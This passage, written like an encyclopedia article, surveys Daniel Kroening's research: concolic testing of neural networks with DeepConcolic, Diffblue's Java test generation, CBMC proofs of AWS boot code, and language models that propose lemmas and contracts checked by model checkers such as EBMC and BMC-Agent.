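From 2018, Kroening published regularly on neural networks. The bibliography site dblp lists work with Hosein Hasanbeig and Alessandro Abate on reinforcement learning under logical constraints, and later papers with Hana Chockler on explaining the decisions of image classifiers. With Youcheng Sun and others, he tried to apply software testing methods to neural networks.

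One such method is concolic testing, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic". A tool runs a program on a concrete input, picks a path that the run did not take, writes that path as a formula, and uses a solver to find an input that follows it. Sun, Wu and colleagues, including Kwiatkowska and Kroening, were the first to apply this method to neural networks, in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their tool is called DeepConcolic.

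In the networks they tested, each hidden neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, sums the results and adds a constant. If the total is negative, the neuron outputs 0 and is inactive; otherwise it outputs the total and is active. A neuron therefore behaves like an `if` statement, and the pattern of active and inactive neurons corresponds to a path through a program. A network with 100 hidden neurons can have up to 2^100 patterns, which is too many to test.

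A coverage criterion replaces this impossible goal with a list of requirements for the test set, and the coverage is the percentage that the tests meet. Sun and colleagues used four criteria:

- **Neuron coverage:** for every hidden neuron, some test activates it. This resembles the rule that tests should execute every statement of a program.
- **Sign-sign coverage:** for every pair of neurons in adjacent layers, two tests show that switching the earlier neuron on or off, while the rest of its layer stays as it was, switches the later one too.
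- **Boundary coverage:** for every neuron, some test pushes its sum above a chosen upper bound and another pushes it below a lower bound.
- **Lipschitz coverage:** in each region of inputs, two tests produce outputs that differ by more than c times the distance between the inputs, for a chosen number c.

DeepConcolic can start from a single image. In the concrete half of each round, it runs the network on its current tests and finds the unmet requirement that some test comes closest to meeting. In the symbolic half, it keeps the earlier layers in the same pattern as in that test and requires the opposite state for the target neuron. Fixing the pattern removes the network's `if`s and leaves only linear equations and inequalities, so a linear-programming solver can find the nearest input that satisfies them. The tool adds this input to the tests and starts again.

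For example, a tiny network might have inputs a and b and a neuron p with the sum a − b, followed by a neuron r with the sum p − 0.5. On the test a = 0.6, b = 0.4, p is active with output 0.2, but r has the sum −0.3 and is inactive. To activate r, the tool keeps p active, so that p = a − b, and requires a − b ≥ 0.5. If distance means the largest change to any input, the nearest solution is a = 0.75, b = 0.25.

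A new image counts as valid only if it is close to an image whose correct label is known. If the network labels the two differently, the new image is an adversarial example, meaning that a small change has caused the network to make a mistake.

### Results and the objection to coverage

Sun and colleagues tested networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They measured distance either by the largest change to any pixel or by the number of changed pixels. For neuron coverage the results were as follows:

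| Data | Distance | Neuron coverage | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | largest change | 97.60% | 13.93% |
| MNIST | pixels changed | 95.91% | 0.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | largest change | 84.98% | 0.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | pixels changed | 98.63% | 5.59% |

DeepXplore, an earlier tool, reached between 77.56% and 83.25% on the same data but finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic had a time limit of 12 hours. Some of the adversarial examples differed from a correctly labelled image in a single pixel. In the Lipschitz test on one MNIST image, the highest ratio of output change to input change was 3.23 among a million random pairs of inputs and 10.38 with DeepConcolic. DeepConcolic did less well on boundary coverage. Sun and colleagues left out the sign-sign coverage results for one of the solving methods because they took too much computation.

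One objection is that coverage may have little to do with faults. A test can find a bug in a program only by executing the faulty statements, but a network's mistakes are not located in particular neurons in this way, so activating every neuron once may reveal very little. The table supports this objection, since the two MNIST test sets have almost the same coverage, but the share of adversarial examples is 26 times higher in one than in the other.

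Sun and colleagues noticed this variation and concluded that researchers should examine coverage criteria under several measures of distance. They called coverage a "proxy metric" for confidence in a network's safety, but did not test how good a proxy it is. *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020), which applied DeepConcolic to a system that tracks vehicles from the air, similarly argues that such testing improves confidence without giving a guarantee, as it does for ordinary software. The adversarial examples are useful even if the coverage figure is not, since each one is an input on which the network fails.

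The tool is also limited because each test must be close to a labelled image. This spares a person from labelling the tests, but it prevents the tool from finding mistakes on images unlike those in the collection. Kroening later worked on this limitation with Isaac Dunn, Hadrien Pouget and Tom Melham. Their paper *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used generative models to make new test images that differ in features such as shape and position.

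DeepConcolic remained in use for some years, and *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) teaches readers how to run it on image classifiers. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) found that concolic methods still focused on the activation of individual neurons, and judged that this gives too shallow a picture of what a network does.

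## Diffblue, Amazon and work with language models

### A company that writes tests

Kroening and Peter Schrammel founded Diffblue in 2016 as a spinout of Oxford's computer science department. Kroening was its chief executive while still a professor. In June 2017 the company raised $22 million (£17 million) from Goldman Sachs and two Oxford investment funds. *Diffblue, a University of Oxford AI spin-out, raises $22 million* (Oxford Department of Computer Science) lists three planned products: a tool that writes tests for existing code, one that finds security holes and produces working exploits, and one that rewrites outdated code. In *DiffBlue secures Goldman Sachs backing for AI suite of products* (Oxford University Innovation, 2017), Kroening said it was "unrealistic to believe that humans can guarantee" the safety and security of increasingly complex software.

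Diffblue's business became its test writer, Diffblue Cover, which generates unit tests for Java. These are small programs that each call one piece of code and compare the result with an expected value. Cover writes regression tests, in which the expected value is whatever the code returns today, so a test fails if a later change alters that result. Nobody has to write a specification, but the tests also treat any existing bugs as correct behavior. For example, a Java version of the `abs` function from the CBMC example returns −2147483648 for the input −2147483648, and a regression test would expect that result.

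In the summer of 2019, Mathew Lodge, previously at the software company Anaconda, became Diffblue's chief executive and Kroening became chief scientist, according to PCR's *Mathew Lodge joins Diffblue as CEO* (2019). In its announcement, Diffblue cited a case study in which Goldman Sachs doubled the test coverage of an old application and saved more than a year of manual work. Goldman Sachs had led Diffblue's 2017 funding round, so it had a financial interest in the company.

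### Why Java was harder than C

A bounded model checker can also generate tests as a by-product. To get a test for a line of code, a user inserts an assertion there that always fails, and the checker's counterexample is an input that reaches the line. In 2018, Kroening, Schrammel, Lucas Cordeiro and two others published JBMC, a bounded model checker for Java bytecode that translates Java into the same intermediate form that CBMC uses.

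Kroening told Junges that bounded model checking was significantly harder for Java than for C. A short Java method may depend on several large libraries, and the checker needs either their code or a model of it. Business software also handles a lot of text and very large data structures, which produce large formulas. Reflection adds another difficulty because it lets a program look up a class or method by name while it is running. If the name comes from a configuration file, the source code does not determine what a call will execute. Some Java programs also modify their own code at run time.

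Diffblue therefore added fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically varied inputs. A fuzzer executes the libraries and reflection with the rest of the program, so it needs no model of them. Fuzzing cannot show that a line of code is unreachable, but this matters less to a company that sells tests than to one that sells proofs. Schrammel told Junges the lesson was that no single tool solves every problem.

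Diffblue (2025) gives most of the credit to another technique, reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns from the scores they receive. The company long used this to distinguish itself from language models. On its website, Diffblue promised code that was "guaranteed to run, compile and be correct", although for a regression test "correct" can only mean that the test matches the program's current behaviour. *Meet the startup using AI to automate code for Citi and JPMorgan* (Smith, 2023) presented the company as evidence that generative AI was not the best way to automate coding.

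Diffblue later began to use language models for test generation, as Schrammel, its chief technology officer, told Junges in 2025. In March 2026 the firm released the Diffblue Testing Agent, which directs other companies' coding agents, such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Diffblue says the product selects what to test, has the coding agent write the tests, runs them, and deals with failures without a developer's help. Large-scale rewriting of old code, one of the three products of 2017, was still "coming soon".

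Diffblue's own benchmark used eight Java projects that had no tests. Its Testing Agent's tests executed 81% of the lines on average, against 32% for tests by senior developers working with Claude Code. But the developers had to stop after two hours or 20 prompts per project, so the benchmark is mainly evidence about saved labour. Diffblue also reports a 2.5-fold advantage in mutation coverage, the share of planted bugs that the tests detect, which measures test quality better than the share of lines executed.

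### Boot code and the Neuron compiler

Before he worked for Amazon, Kroening wrote a paper on its software, *Model checking boot code from AWS data centers* (2018), with five co-authors who were all affiliated with the company. Cook, Khazem and colleagues (2020) later expanded it for a journal. Boot code is the first software a server runs when it is switched on. It runs without the protections of an operating system, and an attacker who controls it can decide what runs afterwards.

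Cook and colleagues used CBMC to prove that 783 lines of this code are memory safe, meaning that they never use a null pointer or access memory outside the regions set aside for them. The code loads and starts a second program. The proof covers every boot configuration, every second program, and every value that the attached devices might return, even if a device is broken. The loops mostly run over arrays of known size, so CBMC could unwind them completely and confirm with unwinding assertions that it had covered every iteration.

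Before this could work, the team had to remove several sources of false alarms and make CBMC faster:

- **Device registers:** boot code controls a device by writing to a fixed address such as 0x1000. Nothing in the C program declares that address as valid memory, so CBMC would report an error at each access. The team added a command that marks such regions as valid.
- **Linker scripts:** the size and position of some buffers appear only in a separate file, the linker script, which places the parts of a program in memory. The team extended CBMC to read this file, and say that no earlier tool for analysing source code did so.
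- **Copying:** much of the code's work consists of copying blocks of memory. CBMC had treated this as a loop over single bytes, and the team replaced the loop with one array operation.

The proof explicitly assumes that the cryptographic, checksum and printing routines have no side effects, and it uses CBMC's model of memory copying in place of Amazon's own routine, so these routines could still contain errors. It also ignores a loop that flashes the console lights when booting fails. The code ran on more than 300,000 servers, according to *Model Checking Boot Code from AWS Data Centers*, an entry in the UK's 2021 research assessment.

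Kroening moved to Amazon around 2020, when his Oxford professorship ended. He has worked on the Neuron Compiler, which translates AI models for Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips. According to his Researchr profile, this work concerns distributed training and inference, where many chips share the work. A mistake in the translation could make a model compute slightly wrong numbers without crashing, and its developers might spend a long time looking for the fault in their data or their design.

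### Guess and check

In the interview with Junges in November 2025, Kroening said language models fit the "guess-and-check" design that he and his colleagues had used in verification tools for many years. In this design, one component proposes an answer and another tests it. Because the test is reliable, the guess can come from any source. He called language models "extremely powerful guessing engines" and said they make hand-coded heuristics "entirely obsolete". Schrammel added that critical systems still need a tool like CBMC for the final assurance, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

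*Neural Model Checking* (2024), by Mirco Giacobbe, Kroening, Abhinandan Pal and Michael Tautschnig, is an earlier example that does not use a language model. The guess is a small neural network, which the researchers train on sample runs of one circuit. The network gives each state of the circuit a number that cannot keep falling forever, which can prove that a required event will eventually happen. A solver then checks these numbers for all possible runs.

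Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2026), in *Large Lemma Miners*, had language models guess the missing parts of inductive invariants for hardware. When the automatic tools fail, an engineer normally has to find these parts, called lemmas. One of their examples is an arbiter, a circuit that shares a resource between two units, 0 and 1. The property is that if unit 1 requests the resource while unit 0 has it, unit 1 gets it in the next cycle. If both units are requesting and at least one has a grant, the circuit flips both grant signals:

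| Grants now (unit 0, unit 1) | Grants in the next cycle | Does unit 1 get the resource? |
|---|---|---|
| on, off | off, on | yes |
| on, on | off, off | no |

The circuit never reaches the state in the second row, but a proof by induction has to consider it unless a lemma excludes it. "The two grants are never both on" is such a lemma. It is inductive because a unit that is not requesting gets no grant, and when both units request, the circuit either turns on exactly one grant, if neither was on, or flips the two signals, which leaves exactly one on. Every variant of the method that Peled and colleagues tried found suitable lemmas for this circuit.

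The prompt contained the circuit, the property and up to four worked examples. In the simpler setup, the researchers sent the same prompt up to five times and pooled the answers. In the agentic setup, the model had up to seven rounds, with feedback after each on which of its lemmas held. Adding counterexamples to the feedback made the results worse, possibly because the messages became much longer.

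The checker is EBMC, a hardware model checker related to CBMC. It discards any lemma that it cannot parse or that has a counterexample within 30 steps. The system orders the rest, putting lemmas that are inductive by themselves first, and adds them to a collection one at a time. After each addition, EBMC tests whether the collection and the property are inductive together. This may miss a combination that would have worked, but a bad lemma cannot lead to a false proof.

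Together, six models solved 98 of the 109 tasks (90%) in the agentic setup and 90 tasks in the simpler one. The best single model, Claude 4.7 Opus, solved 94. These totals are somewhat inflated because 18 of the tasks also served as worked examples, and the models copied the lemmas they had seen. Without those tasks and their close variants, the success rate was 84%.

Peled and colleagues also selected 31 tasks on which at least one of three leading model checkers needed more than ten minutes. With an hour per task, the language models solved 27, the commercial tool JasperGold 25, and the other two tools 13 each. But the language models' total combines the best runs of six models, and the tasks were chosen because a conventional tool had been slow on them. Together, the three conventional tools solved 30. The better argument for the language models is that they fail on different tasks. They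 solved a counter that none of the three tools could solve, but ran out of time on a buffer that the open-source tool rIC3 solved in 0.06 seconds.

Most of the unsolved cases that Peled and colleagues describe involve complicated properties, such as those spanning three or more clock cycles. The models also had trouble when a proof needed an extra lemma about overflow. Peled and colleagues used only small and mid-size open-source circuits, which they caution may not be representative of industrial ones.

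### Agents that propose contracts

When CBMC checks a C function on its own, it is often hard to specify what the function may assume. A contract states these assumptions in a precondition and what the function guarantees when it returns in a postcondition, but few programs come with contracts.

Youcheng Sun, who had worked with Kroening on DeepConcolic, led a project to have language models write them. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) describes the resulting system, BMC-Agent, which uses CBMC as its default checker for C. One example in the paper is `read_u32`, a function from an operating system written largely by AI. The function reads four bytes starting at the address p without checking that there are four bytes to read.

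1. An agent proposes the precondition that p is not null.
2. CBMC finds a counterexample in which p points to fewer than four readable bytes, so the function reads out of bounds.
3. BMC-Agent examines the calls to `read_u32` and finds none that can pass such a p.
4. An agent tightens the precondition to require four readable bytes at p.
5. CBMC proves the function safe under the new contract, and every caller now has to satisfy it.

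To check a caller, BMC-Agent can replace the call to `read_u32` with a stub that returns any value the postcondition allows. The formula stays small because it doesn't include the function's body.

Step 4 is risky because adding a precondition that excludes the offending input can silence any alarm, even if the bug is real. BMC-Agent therefore has the solver check that known callers satisfy the new precondition. This check cannot cover callers outside the program. `read_u32` is public, so other software could still pass it a short buffer.

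A counterexample must also pass four tests before it becomes a bug report. First, BMC-Agent replaces the stubs with the real functions and reruns CBMC on the same inputs. It then works upwards through the callers, checking at each call whether the caller could supply those inputs. Next, an agent writes a program meant to trigger the fault, and BMC-Agent compiles and runs it. Finally, an agent judges whether the situation could arise on the real system, a step Sun and colleagues call the realism audit.

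CBMC alone found the error in 10 of 29 Linux driver programs with a known reachable error, while BMC-Agent found it in 18. On simpler programs from an Amazon library, both caught all seven bugs and proved 18 of 20 correct programs correct.

The team also confirmed 68 defects in 11 open-source projects by reading the source code. Thirty-two were in u-boot, a program that starts devices, and one was in driver code for the Trainium and Inferentia chips. They also sent 42 fixes to the Linux developers, who had accepted 14 by 23 November 2026. Those 14 are the most convincing results because the people who accepted them had no part in the research.

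A function that passes has been shown to be safe only within the chosen bounds and under contracts that a language model proposed. The method also misses whole classes of bugs. In the AI-written operating system, it found no functions that failed to behave as documented, for example by reporting success after a partial failure. FM-Agent, a rival system that uses language models for the reasoning, found six such bugs.

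### Zero false alarms

Kroening told Junges that the defining measure for critical software is trust, and that a high rate of false alarms destroys developers' confidence in a tool. He said CBMC provides "the crucial piece to achieve zero false positives". The results on the Amazon library benchmarks, which are complete programs, support this, as CBMC raised no false alarms on the 20 correct ones.

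It is a different matter when CBMC checks functions in isolation. Sun and colleagues give these figures for 600 functions of the operating system:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Counterexample records from CBMC | 3,670 |
| Groups, after merging by function and type of error | 785 |
| Groups that reached the realism audit | 161 |
| Bug reports | 43 |
| Bugs that people confirmed in the source code | 21 |

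So about half of the final reports were invalid, or valid only under further assumptions about the system. FM-Agent did considerably worse, with 20 confirmed bugs from 120 reports, which suggests that the formal checker reduces false alarms.

The remaining ones do not show that CBMC reasons incorrectly. The short buffer in `read_u32` really does cause an out-of-bounds read, but the harness is wrong to allow that input, because the rest of the program never supplies it. The boot code had the same problem when CBMC had no information about which addresses belonged to devices. Kroening's claim therefore holds for a program with an accurate description of its surroundings, but nobody has written that description for most large software.

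BMC-Agent relies partly on a language model's proposals, and a solver can check only some of them. When Sun and colleagues switched off the realism audit in a trial on 47 functions, the number of confirmed bugs fell from 11 to one, because the audit also helps the system decide which contracts to repair. BMC-Agent may also dismiss a real bug that appears only on the target hardware, because the programs that try to trigger a fault run on an ordinary computer.
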